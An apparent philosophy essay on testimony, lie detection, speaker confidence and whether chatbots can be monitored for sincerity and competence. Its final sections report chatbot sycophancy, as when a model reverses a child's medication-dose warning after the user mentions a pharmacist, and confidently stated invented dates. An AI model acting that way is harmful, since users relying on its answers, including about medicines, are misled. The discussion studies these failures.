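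Michaelian thinks a hearer who lacks knowledge when she is first told something may gain it later. Park and colleagues asked 202 students how they had discovered a lie they had been told. About 32 percent had learned of it from others, 18 percent from physical evidence and 14 percent from a confession. Only 2 percent had relied on the liar's behaviour alone, and fewer than 15 percent had caught the lie when it was told. The sample was not representative, and the researchers warned against relying on the exact percentages. Still, if a friend lies about where he was on Saturday, somebody will probably mention it eventually. On Michaelian's view, a hearer who still believes her friend some weeks later may therefore know what she was at first only justified in believing. But if a passing stranger lies about something trivial, the truth may never come out.

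Cyril learns from his wife that she was working late, although he would have believed her if she had lied. If Fricker trusts her intuition about this case, she would not accept sensitivity as a condition on knowledge. But her claim that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner is empirical, and the experiments count against it regardless of what knowledge requires.

The philosopher Joseph Shieber made a related criticism in 2012. Grodniewicz summarises it as the claim that liars don't share a single set of signs, that people are not especially good at spotting the signs that exist, and that neither professional experience nor training helps much. Fricker reads Shieber as saying that ordinary hearers don't meet the standards philosophers have set for them, and she directs her reply mainly at him.

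### Fricker's reply

Fricker doesn't dispute that people detect lies badly in the experiments, but she denies that this shows how well they do elsewhere. If researchers filled a building with holograms, trick mirrors and paintings designed to fool the eye, visitors would make many mistakes about what they saw, but this wouldn't show that eyesight is unreliable in general. The same goes for Ella, the teenager who was good at spotting lies until she changed schools. Testing her on her new classmates would show nothing about how well she had done among her old friends.

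Grodniewicz objects that this makes Fricker's claim almost impossible to test. To measure Ella's ability before and after the move, researchers would have to recreate her old school and then, a few months later, her new one. Each pupil might also need a separate experiment, because each meets a slightly different set of people. The studies closest to what Fricker wants are about friends, couples, and parents and children. Many found that people detect lies less accurately in close relationships than between strangers, and the others found accuracy no higher than 65 percent.

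Graham adds that the reviews already include lies by murderers and by suspects in police interviews, which researchers could check against evidence that emerged later. The evidence makes it unlikely that most people can judge sincerity from manner in most settings, though there may be small groups like Ella's, where people seldom lie and blush when they do.

A better reply for Fricker is that the experiments isolate demeanour and remove most of what a hearer would normally use. A judge watches a series of similar strangers, each speaking briefly on the same topic. In ordinary life, a hearer can also go by the speaker's social role, past record and motives. Graham gives the example of a shop assistant who says whether the shop has a shoe in a certain size. The customer can tell, without studying his face, that he has no reason to lie.

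Levine's cheating experiment offers some support for this. His judges watched confessions as well as denials, and some of the confessions were false ones that he had asked students who hadn't cheated to record. The judges assessed 95 percent of the true confessions correctly, but only 12 percent of the false ones. Graham thinks judges believe nearly every confession because people have little reason to confess to something they didn't do. None of the 126 students falsely confessed of their own accord, so believing confessions would have served the judges very well if Levine hadn't requested false ones.

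However, the judges barely distinguished true confessions from false ones. They believed 95 percent of the true and 88 percent of the false, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1. Their knowledge of motives helped them estimate how often confessions are true, but not identify the false ones. A speaker's role or past record can be useful in the same way. If a few people tell most of the lies, a hearer may learn more from finding out whether the speaker is one of them than from watching the speaker's eyes.

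Shieber also cites experiments on how people judge competence. People are more willing to believe someone who presents himself as a doctor, and dresses like one, when the subject is medicine. They are also more willing to obey a person in a guard's uniform than one in work clothes. This can look gullible, since anyone can put on a uniform, but Fricker answers that hearers have to rely on outward signs of competence because they can't perceive competence itself. She compares this to finding marmalade in a supermarket by reading the labels. The shopper usually gets marmalade without tasting it first, because most jars labelled "marmalade" contain it.

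Trusting a speaker because they wear a white coat would fail in a society whose medical schools turned out greedy and incompetent doctors. The coat is therefore useful evidence only while other people, such as examiners and employers, keep most incompetent doctors from practising, and a hearer who relies on it depends on their work.

Graham accepts that a speaker's role, record and motive can be good evidence, but he thinks they can't replace manner in Fricker's theory. He reads Fricker as holding that a hearer can more or less perceive that a speaker is trustworthy. This would always give the hearer a reason to trust the speaker that doesn't rest on anyone else's word. But hearers often learn about a speaker's role or record from other people's testimony, and sometimes they know nothing about either.

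This reading attributes more to Fricker than *Against Gullibility* claims, since she says there only that hearers sometimes, not always, have independent evidence. Michaelian argues that she still needs such evidence to be common, because otherwise most of what people believe on others' word would be unjustified. Fricker is willing to consider that result. She says that a theory of testimony doesn't have to approve of people's present habits, and that many hearers may need to become more cautious. At the very least, she thinks they can learn in which situations they are bad at spotting liars, and suspend judgement in those.

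The monitoring requirement is therefore less useful than it first seemed. Fricker lets a hearer assume that a speaker is sincere if the hearer has watched for signs of insincerity and found none. If liars seldom show such signs, finding none is weak evidence, and the assumption rests almost entirely on how honest people in the hearer's community are. The experiments are less of a problem for what Fricker says about competence, because they test whether people can detect lies, and she had already said that honest error is hard to detect from a speaker's manner. Graham suspects that people are no better at judging competence by manner, but he leaves that research aside, and a speaker who doesn't know the answer may behave differently from one who is hiding it.

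### Can an anti-reductionist require monitoring?

Even if hearers ought to monitor, reductionism may still be wrong. Michaelian reports that Goldberg and Henderson defend a requirement to monitor without reductionism by comparing testimony with memory. When someone seems to remember locking the door, some process checks whether the memory is vivid and fits her other beliefs. If it finds nothing wrong, she believes she locked the door, without first gathering evidence that her memory is reliable. Goldberg and Henderson think people can accept testimony in the same way. The process doesn't have to provide a reason to trust the speaker, so long as it would stop the hearer from believing him if something were wrong.

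Grodniewicz quotes a version of this view that Goldberg published in 2007. On this version, a hearer is justified in accepting a statement if there are no good, undefeated reasons against accepting it and she accepted it through a process that would have responded to such reasons. She needs to be alert to them but doesn't have to search for them.

In her response, Fricker explained that by a gullible person she means roughly someone whose way of responding to testimony doesn't screen out falsehoods. A trusting hearer who does screen them out would not be gullible in this sense. But Fricker had already argued that a right to trust is no longer presumptive if it comes with a duty to be alert, so she could say that such a hearer meets her requirement.

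The two views still differ, as Ruth's case at the bus stop shows. Both allow her to believe the man about the time. When he recommends a dose of medicine, Fricker requires evidence that he knows about medicines, while Goldberg allows Ruth to believe him unless there is a reason not to. Goldberg could agree with Fricker about this case by saying that there is such a reason, because people are often wrong about doses. But his view would still be anti-reductionist, because it doesn't require evidence in the man's favour.

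Michaelian thinks the comparison with memory fails. Psychologists have found that monitoring their memories helps people tell real ones from merely apparent ones, whereas the lie-detection experiments suggest that monitoring speakers hardly works. Graham likewise says that Goldberg and Henderson should give up their requirement.

This argument is too hasty if monitoring includes checking what the speaker says against what the hearer already believes. Herbert notes that Goldberg has this kind of check in mind, and that the experiments don't seem to test it. Grodniewicz describes research on language comprehension suggesting that people make this check automatically. For example, they don't accept "Soft soap is edible", because it conflicts with what they know. But they seem to take in much of what they read or hear before they consider the source's credibility. This kind of check should stop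 glaring falsehoods, but it offers little protection against plausible ones on unfamiliar subjects.

### Is monitoring redundant?

Herbert argues that reliable belief doesn't require monitoring, even if people are good at it, because wherever monitoring is reliable, blind trust is reliable too. He imagines a jar with 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. Someone who inspected each marble before choosing would tend to pick red, but so would someone wearing a blindfold. He thinks testimony resembles the jar because a social norm of truth-telling makes people usually honest. Liars feel guilty, the people they deceive resent them, and others disapprove.

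Herbert grants for the sake of argument that monitoring is still more reliable than blind trust, say 91.5 percent against 90, but denies that knowledge requires the most reliable method available. If shops began to sell spectacles that gave wearers better than normal sight, people without them would still know what they saw. Similarly, someone with a calculator in her pocket can still know the answer to a sum she does in her head. This seems right, so a small gain in reliability can't make monitoring necessary for knowledge.

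Herbert's argument is less convincing when a hearer has better evidence than the speaker's manner. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, monitoring can't be very reliable unless most speakers are honest anyway. But if a hearer had evidence with a ratio of 10, perhaps from checking a speaker's record, then at a base rate of 0.5 about 91 percent of what she accepted would be true, against 50 percent for blind trust. Monitoring would then be reliable where blind trust was not. Herbert also says that the experiments may not affect monitoring that relies only on the hearer's own beliefs.

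A norm of truth-telling encourages people to say what they believe, but honest speakers still make mistakes about things like medicines or medieval battles. On some subjects the base rate of true statements could be low even if nobody lied, and a hearer who trusted everyone would then form many false beliefs. Fricker's demand for evidence of competence applies to subjects like these.

Grodniewicz argues that hearers seldom catch a lie in time to avoid believing it, but that some of them sometimes discover one, which makes lying risky and therefore less common. If nobody ever checked anything, people might lie more. A hearer can safely trust without checking as long as enough other people do check. This is a reason for a community to keep discovering lies, mostly after the fact, but not a reason to require each hearer to monitor each speaker. Grodniewicz treats it as support for anti-reductionism.

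Fricker still has her other reason for requiring monitoring, which is that a hearer must be able to defend what she believes. Herbert leaves room for a reason of this kind. But saying that the speaker seemed normal is a weak defence, since most liars seem normal too. The hearer could defend her belief better by saying what his job is, how often he has been right before, or that he had nothing to gain by lying.

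## Hesitation and confidence as signs of knowledge in human speakers

An honest speaker who is wrong may still give the hearer some warning if he is unsure. The colleague who paused before guessing 2001 could tell that his memory was failing him, whereas the man whose watch has stopped gives no warning because he has no doubts about the time. Psychologists have studied speakers like the colleague mainly by asking people general-knowledge questions. Their results support monitoring more than the experiments on lies do, although the cues are still fairly weak.

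### Why people hesitate

Someone asked for the capital of Switzerland searches her memory and, as she does, forms an impression of whether she knows the answer. Psychologists call this impression the feeling of knowing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that the familiarity of the question affects this feeling first. If the question seems familiar enough, the person goes on to search for an answer, and how much comes to mind then affects the feeling too.

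The feeling of knowing can mislead because what comes to mind may be wrong. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) tested a model in which the feeling depends on how much partial information people can retrieve, so it is only as accurate as that information. Many people asked to name the capital of Australia think of Sydney straight away and may say it without hesitating, although the capital is Canberra.

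A long search for an answer delays the speaker's reply, and she may fill the gap with "uh" or "um". The mental effort can also change her voice. According to *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021), it tends to tighten the vocal folds, which raises the pitch, and to slow articulation. In effortless speech, pitch and loudness usually fall towards the end of an utterance, because air pressure below the vocal folds drops as the speaker breathes out. Effort can disturb this pattern, which may be why unsure answers often end on a rising pitch.

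Speakers also hesitate on purpose. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue that fillers are among the signals people use alongside their main message to comment on their own performance, for example to tell the listener about a delay. A speaker may also sound unsure so that he loses less face if his answer turns out to be wrong. A hearer can't rely on deliberate signals in the same way as on the effects of effort, because a speaker who wants to seem knowledgeable can try to leave them out.

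### What unsure speakers do, and what listeners notice

Much of the research uses a method that the psychologist J. T. Hart introduced in 1965. Participants answer factual questions aloud, then go through the questions again and rate how sure they are that they would recognise the right answer in a list. Finally they take a multiple-choice test, and the researchers compare the ratings with the test results.

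Smith and Clark used this method in *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993), with questions such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. According to the summary of their results in Krahmer and Swerts's *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech* (2005), unsure speakers took longer to answer and used more fillers. They also tended to end on a rising pitch and add hedges such as "I guess".

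Krahmer and Swerts then filmed 20 adults answering 40 questions. The experimenter sat behind a screen, so the speakers couldn't tell from the experimenter's face whether they were right. When unsure, the adults again delayed, used fillers and raised their pitch, and they were also more likely to move their eyebrows or pull what the researchers call "funny faces". Among 21 children aged seven and eight, the differences between sure and unsure answers were smaller and less often statistically significant.

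Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, found that listeners thought a speaker less likely to know the answer when it came after a longer delay or ended on a rising pitch. In a second experiment by Krahmer and Swerts, adults and children watched recorded answers and estimated how sure each speaker was. Both groups judged adult speakers more accurately than child speakers, and adults were the more accurate judges.

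Listeners also apply these cues to individual sentences. *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* (2020) reports that hesitations changed whether people judged a sentence to be true, but only for the sentences that contained them. Rising intonation had a similar effect. The researchers thought it more likely that participants were reasoning about how certain the speaker was than that hesitant sentences were harder to process. This fits Fricker's definition of trustworthiness, which applies to a single utterance. Other parts of a speaker's manner may not cancel the effect. PsyPost's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* describes two experiments in which gestures didn't make up for hesitant speech.

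### From the speaker's certainty to the truth

These studies mostly show that listeners can tell how sure a speaker is. That helps them judge whether an answer is true only if the speaker's certainty varies with his accuracy. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite an earlier study by Stephenson that found an average within-person correlation of 0.48 between confidence and accuracy. A person's confident answers were more often right than the same person's hesitant ones, but this doesn't mean that confident people know more than hesitant people.

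An invented example shows how much information can disappear between the truth of an answer and its delivery. Suppose a speaker feels sure of 90 percent of his correct answers and 40 percent of his wrong ones. His feeling of sureness then has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25. Suppose also that he answers without hesitation 80 percent of the time when he feels sure and 30 percent of the time when he doesn't, whether or not he is right. The hearer will then get an unhesitating answer with probability

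0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 when he is right, and

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 when he is wrong.

An unhesitating answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the speaker is right 80 percent of the time overall, an unhesitating answer is about 86 percent likely to be true, and a hesitant one about 67 percent. The hearer learns something from the speaker's manner, but she would be wrong to believe every unhesitating answer or reject every hesitant one.

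The example assumes that the speaker's manner depends only on how sure he feels. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, tested whether the voice also reflects accuracy directly. Each of the 40 participants sat alone at a screen, with no listener to impress. An invented two-syllable word, such as "bazin", appeared for 16 milliseconds before another image covered it. Participants then saw two similar words, said aloud the one they thought had appeared, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

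In the 9,033 usable answers, confident speakers were louder, and their pitch tended to rise and then fall, while unsure speakers tended to show the opposite pattern. When the researchers statistically separated the effects of confidence and accuracy, loudness varied with accuracy, while pitch at the end of the word varied only with confidence. Even when participants said they were confident, their pitch was higher in part of the word if they were right. Their voices therefore contained some information about their accuracy that was missing from their ratings.

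However, a computer program that analysed the recordings distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a score of only about 60 percent, on sets in which half the answers were correct. If that score is roughly the share it classified correctly, the likelihood ratio is about 60/40, or 1.5 again. People might do worse than the program, but a single word provides less evidence than an ordinary answer, which may include a long pause, an "um" and a hedge.

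Speaking speed was an inconsistent cue. Confident participants took longer to pronounce the word, whereas earlier researchers had found that confident people speak faster. The pause before an answer is also hard to interpret. Goupil and Aucouturier cite two studies in which observers could infer other people's confidence from response times only if they had done the task themselves. Similarly, a hearer who knows little about medieval history may not know which questions should make a historian pause.

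### How hesitation misleads

A hesitant speaker may seem dishonest when he is only unsure. Goupil and colleagues played 20 French speakers pairs of recordings with pitch, loudness and speed randomly altered by computer. In one session the listeners chose the voice that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the one that sounded more dishonest. They associated a falling pitch with both certainty and honesty, and the overall vocal patterns behind the two judgements were very similar. Fricker treats sincerity and competence as separate parts of trustworthiness, but a listener may struggle to tell from the voice alone which one is missing.

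*Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* describes a deception game in which speakers were more likely to be telling the truth when they paused, but the players who had to guess took pauses as a sign of lying. A hearer who treats hesitation as evidence of doubt may be right much of the time, but treating it as evidence of deceit would have misled her in this game.

A rising pitch doesn't always show doubt. Brennan (1992), in *Intonation as a Presentational Resource in Conversation*, had pairs of students talk without seeing each other while one described a location on a map and the other moved a car icon to it. In some trials the describer could watch the icon on her screen. If it hadn't moved, she was more likely to end a phrase on a rising pitch, although she knew where the location was. Brennan suggests that she was trying to get a response from her partner.

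People also differ in how well they judge their own knowledge and in how confident they are in general. One person's pause may mean that he is close to guessing, while another person pauses before everything he says. A pause is therefore more useful to a listener who knows how the speaker normally talks than to a stranger.

### The confidence heuristic and the cost of being wrong

People often don't know a speaker well enough to interpret his manner in this way, so they fall back on a simpler rule that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. According to this heuristic, knowing the answer makes a speaker sound sure, and listeners then find him more convincing. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both parts together in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. They gave pairs of participants a shared financial interest in identifying a target, such as a face, but gave only one member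 of each pair strong information about it before the two conferred. The results supported the heuristic, and the effect was much larger for geometric shapes than for faces.

The effect was similar whether the partners talked face to face or communicated by computer, so it doesn't seem to depend on seeing the other person. But the partners in these experiments had the same interests and no reason to bluff. A salesman or a rival expert may want people to believe him whether or not he knows the answer, and he can exploit the same rule.

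*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) used imaginary court cases to study how people judge a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. In the second of its two experiments, as described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

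Both witnesses had made an error, so the participants weren't just counting mistakes. The confident witness had been sure of something false, which suggested that she might also be wrong about the accident, however sure she was. The uncertain witness had at least expressed doubt about the claim that turned out to be false. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney drew a similar conclusion from two experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. They argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue when they have no other information, but rely on a speaker's calibration once they have evidence about it.

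This reaction gives speakers a reason not to exaggerate. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that speakers who express more confidence commit themselves more strongly to what they say. They lose more, perhaps in reputation, if their claims prove unreliable, and their willingness to risk this gives others a reason to believe them. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, describe the same trade-off, in which commitment makes people more likely to accept a message but harms the speaker more if the message proves unreliable.

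Reputation keeps confidence informative only where people discover enough mistakes and connect them with the speaker, and where the speaker cares what they think. Suppose that sounding sure gains a speaker one unit of influence, and that being caught in a confident error loses him five. If listeners discover every error, he gains on average by sounding sure only when his chance of being wrong is below 20 percent. Above that, he does better to hedge, so listeners can learn something about his accuracy from his confidence. If they discover only one error in five, each confident error loses him one unit on average, and he gains by sounding sure unless he is certain to be wrong.

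It also does little to restrain someone who doesn't know that his confidence is unwarranted. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth point out that an eyewitness may think "I was there, so I should know" and fill in details he doesn't clearly remember. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer could make this worse. A witness picks a suspect from a line-up with little confidence, and the officer tells him that he clearly made the right choice. He expresses more confidence the next time somebody asks, and by the trial he may identify an innocent person with complete and honest conviction. His memory hasn't improved, but the jury sees only his later confidence, which is worse evidence than his first, hesitant answer.

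### What writing removes

If the colleague had answered by email, the reader would not have heard his pause or the sound of his voice. She could conclude little from a reply that arrived an hour later, since he might have been at lunch. He could also have replaced a first guess before sending, so she would see the same words whether he had remembered the year at once or struggled to recall it.

He could still have written "2001, I think", and Pulford and colleagues' results suggest that partners can convey confidence without being in the same room. But a written hedge depends on what the writer chooses to disclose and on a shared understanding of the words. Goupil and Aucouturier note that people who state their confidence explicitly have to adjust to each other's way of expressing it, and that languages offer different ways to do so. The reader may know that her colleague says "I think"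 only when he has real doubts, but she can't know this about a stranger.

Writing can preserve the role of reputation better than it preserves tone of voice. The colleague signs his email, so he can be blamed if 2001 is wrong, whereas an anonymous author risks less. But an editor may have cut even a named author's hedges to make the text more readable. An encyclopedia article that several people have written and revised may read just as smoothly where one contributor guessed as where another knew the subject well.

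## Whether a language model can be monitored for sincerity and competence

The people who write and revise an encyclopedia article have beliefs about its subject, so a reader can at least ask whether they were honest and knew what they were writing about. Fricker assumes a speaker like this in her two conditions for trustworthiness. The first, sincerity, requires the speaker to believe what she knowingly asserts. It isn't clear what this would mean for a chatbot that gives 2002 as the year of Kalai's doctorate.

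Her second condition has the same problem, because she defines competence in terms of sincerity. A speaker is competent about P if P would be true were he to assert it sincerely. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it never asserts anything sincerely, so it always fails the first condition and the second never applies. Taken literally, the definition then makes every chatbot answer untrustworthy, even the answer that Paris is the capital of France.

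Fricker began with a simpler definition, on which a speaker is trustworthy about a claim if the claim would be true were she to assert it. She then divided trustworthiness into sincerity and competence because a hearer can try to assess these. If "output" replaces "assert", the simpler definition fits a chatbot without mentioning belief. But the reader would still need a way to assess the chatbot's trustworthiness, so she would have to know what to look for in place of sincerity.

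### What could replace sincerity

Readers may not need to monitor chatbots for sincerity. A speaker who can't intend to deceive can't lie, so a reader who is sure that chatbots have no intentions could watch only for errors. Several philosophers hold views that suggest this. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, says that chatbots don't produce their outputs with communicative intentions, and that it may sometimes be more rational to trust them than to trust other people. Anders Schoubye and Anandi Hattiangadi argue that the outputs mean something only as far as users give them meaning, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's project report *Linguistic and Epistemological Perspectives on Testimony*. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, discusses Billy Wheeler's proposal that a machine counts as a testifier if it can deceive people or withhold information to suit the situation.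 Iizuka doubts that ChatGPT had this ability, though he was writing about the chatbots of 2023.

However, a chatbot can give a false answer for reasons other than a lack of information. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) includes it among the characteristics that affect when people may rely on what an AI system tells them. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether ten millilitres of the syrup is safe for her daughter, and it answers that this is too much. She asks again, adding that a pharmacist recommended ten, and it now answers that ten is fine. The chatbot was able to produce the right answer, but her mention of the pharmacist changed it. In a person, Fricker's sincerity condition would cover this, since someone who says what he thinks Ruth wants to hear doesn't believe what he is saying.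 If sincerity no longer applies, Ruth has to count the change as incompetence, although a better-informed model might do the same thing. Her best remedy is to ask without revealing what answer she expects.

Another proposal is to look for sincerity in the people who make or supply the system. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If a hospital put a chatbot on its website and accepted responsibility for its answers, Ruth could ask whether the hospital was being honest with her, a question she knows how to think about.

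For Fricker, though, sincerity belongs to a single utterance. Nobody at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would give 2002 as the year of Kalai's doctorate, so nobody there believed or disbelieved it. Sparrow et al. themselves warn against holding people responsible for claims they haven't asserted. OpenAI's aims were also the same whether the answer was true or false. Knowing a company's aims might help a reader choose between two companies' chatbots, but it wouldn't help her tell one chatbot's true answers from its false ones. Those aims may be mixed, too. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the industry is moving towards business models that depend on keeping users. They say developers will have to make models that people want to use without harming users' long-term interests.

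Sincerity could also mean a match between a model's internal state and its output. The title of a 2023 paper by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which Marchal and colleagues cite, expresses this idea, *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying*. Researchers who train models to express their uncertainty faithfully are working towards such a match, at least for confidence. On this view, each of the three false birthdays that a DeepSeek model gave for Kalai had a second fault. The model stated each date without a hedge, although the disagreement between its answers suggests that it assigned no date a high probability. Ruth's second answer about the syrup may also be a mismatch, if the model's internal state still favoured the first.

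This version is the closest to what Fricker wanted from sincerity, because a match can hold for one answer and fail for the next. It also lets the reader leave aside whether models have beliefs, since she needs only some internal state that varies with the truth and affects the output. Marchal and colleagues similarly say that AI systems can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentions, provided they reliably track the truth.

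But a reader can't see the model's internal state, so she would need a sign in the text that it doesn't match the answer. A nervous liar's voice may rise, but nothing guarantees that a model's wording changes when there is such a mismatch. Researchers who can inspect the model directly must still decide what state to look for. Suppose they trained a second program to distinguish the internal activity behind true statements from that behind false ones. The program might have learned to recognise statements that are common in the training text, and would then classify a popular myth as sincere and true.

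### Competence without common knowledge about people

On Fricker's account, Ruth may take a stranger's word for the time because people are nearly always right about such things and everybody knows it. Her evidence comes from a lifetime of experience with people, not from anything she knows about this man. His eyes and memory are much like hers, and he probably learned to read a watch in much the same way.

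She knows from the same background knowledge which abilities go together. If the man could explain the tax rules on inheritance, she would assume he could count the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". It occurs once. In ten trials, DeepSeek's V3 model answered two or three, and some answers from other companies' chatbots were as high as six and seven. Yet all of these systems could write fluent essays on difficult subjects.

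A word in the user's question is about the closest thing a text-only chatbot has to a familiar object in its surroundings. If a person had told Ruth how many Ds were in a word he was looking at, she could have assumed by default that he was right. DeepSeek's R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, counted the letters reliably. So a reader who learned that one DeepSeek model miscounted letters couldn't assume that another did too.

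*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* connects such failures with what researchers call the jagged frontier: a model may do impressively well on some tasks and fail unexpectedly on neighbouring ones. The paper points out that professionals may not know when a system has moved from competence to failure. People have uneven abilities too, but Ruth has met many clever people who are bad with money, so a brilliant surgeon who was hopeless with it wouldn't surprise her. Nothing in her experience of people would lead her to expect that someone who can write an essay can't count to one.

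A hearer's knowledge of people can also lead her to overestimate a model. People who don't know someone else's birthday seldom name a day, so a person who names one has usually learned it. A hearer who applied this reasoning to any of the DeepSeek model's three dates would have wrongly concluded that it knew Kalai's birthday.

The birthday example also shows why a lucky answer shouldn't count as competent. Suppose the model had given the right date on its fourth attempt. Kalai's birthday doesn't change, so the date would still have been right in slightly different circumstances, and the model seems to count as competent on Fricker's definition. Fricker admits a similar difficulty with necessary truths and laws of nature. It is more useful here to ask, as she does in her later work on reliability, whether the model might easily have given a false answer, and its first three attempts show that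 it might.

Ruth could ask the man who recommended a dose whether he was a pharmacist and accept his answer by default, but she can't accept a chatbot's answers about itself this way. If she asks whether it knows about children's medicines, or whether it looked up the dose, it generates the reply the same way it generates any other text. The reply may be correct, but what Ruth knows about people gives her no reason to assume so. She would need separate evidence that this model describes itself accurately.

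Fricker's default positions hold only because certain things happen to be true of people, so similar defaults could still hold for chatbots if the right things became true of them. If chatbots were nearly always right about the capitals of countries, and this were common knowledge, a reader could assume that a chatbot was right about Canberra while staying alert for signs to the contrary. Both conditions may already hold for capitals. But she would have to learn each default separately and know that it applied to the model she was using, which the developer might have changed since she last used it.

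### Barometers and fake testimony

If a reader can't rely on what she knows about people, she might treat the chatbot as an instrument, much as she treats a barometer. Fricker doesn't count this as testimony, because matching creatures' noises with the state of the world is a quite different mechanism from understanding what a speaker says. Her second reason is that a reader would learn little this way from a full human language, because she would find few correlations between utterances and the state of the world.

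The second reason also applies to chatbots. A barometer has a limited range of readings, and its owner can compare each of them with the weather many times. A chatbot may never produce the same sentence twice, so a reader can't record how often each one is true. She could record how often it is right about topics such as dissertation titles or drug doses, but she has to understand its answers to sort them by topic. This makes her unlike Fricker's barometer reader, who never treats the noises as meaningful speech. But unlike Ruth at the bus stop, she doesn't explain the sentence by what somebody wanted to tell her.

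Iizuka avoids choosing between testifier and instrument by asking how the reader takes the chatbot's output. If she believes exactly what the sentence says, she is regarding the chatbot as a testifier. If she interprets the output and believes something else based on it, she is regarding the chatbot as an instrument. He compares the second case to reading a clock that shows 1:55:06, from which most people conclude only that it is about five to two. Similarly, a reader who knew that chatbots often get dates slightly wrong might conclude from "2002" that Kalai finished his doctorate in the early 2000s. If she had used DeepSeek's chatbot, which gave 2005, even "the early 2000s" might have been too precise.

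Believing an instrument also requires evidence. Iizuka sets out Ernest Sosa's theory, on which the instrument must actually be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a reason to assume that it is, such as a run of good results or somebody's recommendation. This is quite close to local reductionism. A careful owner also monitors her barometer, in that she would notice if the needle stuck. Even with the barometer exclusion, then, a reader can learn things from a chatbot, though Fricker wouldn't count them as knowledge from testimony. The reader would have to notice faults in a machine, which may look nothing like shiftiness or doubt.

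Fricker later discussed chatbots directly in *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023), a talk to an Oxford philosophy group. She said that the basic case of testimony is one person telling another something face to face. Letters, newspapers, broadcasts and even anonymous internet pages differ from this case to varying degrees, she said, but they all originate with people. She called what Alexa, Siri, ChatGPT and the "polite young man" who gives directions on her phone produce fake testimony, because it achieves the effect its human creators intend by mimicking an intentional act of communication without being one.

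In the talk, she then asked how far this affects the way such testimony can spread information. Her article on the same subject, *On the metaphysical and epistemic contrasts between human and AI testimony*, appeared in the journal Inquiry in 2025. Marchal and colleagues cite it among works claiming that AI systems don't have justified beliefs and communicative intentions in the way humans do.

Even if the output is fake, people may still be justified in believing it. A driver who follows her phone's directions usually arrives, and she seems justified in expecting to, although no person is giving her the directions. But if Fricker is right, she has to justify her belief from what she knows about maps, satellites and past journeys, because she can't suppose, as Ruth does, that somebody wanted to help, checked the facts and reported them.

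*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an online essay, draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that people who read each other's words care mainly about the thinking behind them, that language models had no such thinking behind their text as of 2025, and that nobody should pass on a model's text as if a person had written it. On Fricker's account of competence, the source of a text matters even to a reader who cares only about the facts. Such a reader has more reason to believe "He finished in 2002" from someone who has seen the dissertation than from someone who is guessing. This is a reason to reject the view, which the essay considers, that only the text matters because two people could produce identical texts by different routes.

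### Testimony-like output and credible advice

Other philosophers think the theory of testimony remains useful even if chatbots don't testify. Bell recommends modelling AI systems as testifiers, that is, reasoning about them as if they were human speakers without attributing intentions to them. Bell takes the method from Mary Hesse's account of how scientists use analogies. A conclusion about people carries over to a model only if the two share the properties the conclusion depends on.

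This test can be used to decide which inferences Fricker's hearer may keep. Ruth's inference from a speaker's past accuracy on a subject to his present accuracy requires only that the source perform consistently on that subject, which a model may do. Her inference from a calm manner to sincerity requires that lying be stressful, or at least that it show in a person's behaviour. No such connection is known in models, so she has to drop this inference. The test is harder to apply to hedges. A person may write "I think" because he feels unsure, but whether anything comparable produces those words in a model depends on how its developers trained it.

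*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* retains the competence requirement and adds that a competent source must recognise and communicate the limits of its reliability, which the paper calls epistemic humility. Humility is separate from accuracy, since an accurate system could overstate its certainty, and a system that invents an answer could appropriately mark it as unverified. The paper also requires a system to tell users what to do about a limitation, and to keep indicating it when they question an answer or ask for confirmation. A chatbot that met this last requirement would have repeated its warning about the syrup after Ruth mentioned the pharmacist.

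Humility in this sense would give a reader something to monitor. The paper adds that a generic disclaimer isn't enough. A warning at the end of every answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, would rather assess models for credibility than for trustworthiness. Unlike Fricker, he uses "trustworthiness" to mean reliability plus something more, usually goodwill towards the person relying on it. AI systems care about nothing, so they can't have goodwill, although developers can try to align them with ethical values instead. A credible adviser must know the field and be truthful, and its motive must be an orientation towards truth. The two standards can lead to different advice, because a trustworthy adviser considers everything that matters for Ruth's good, while a credible one gives her the expert information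 and leaves her to weigh it.

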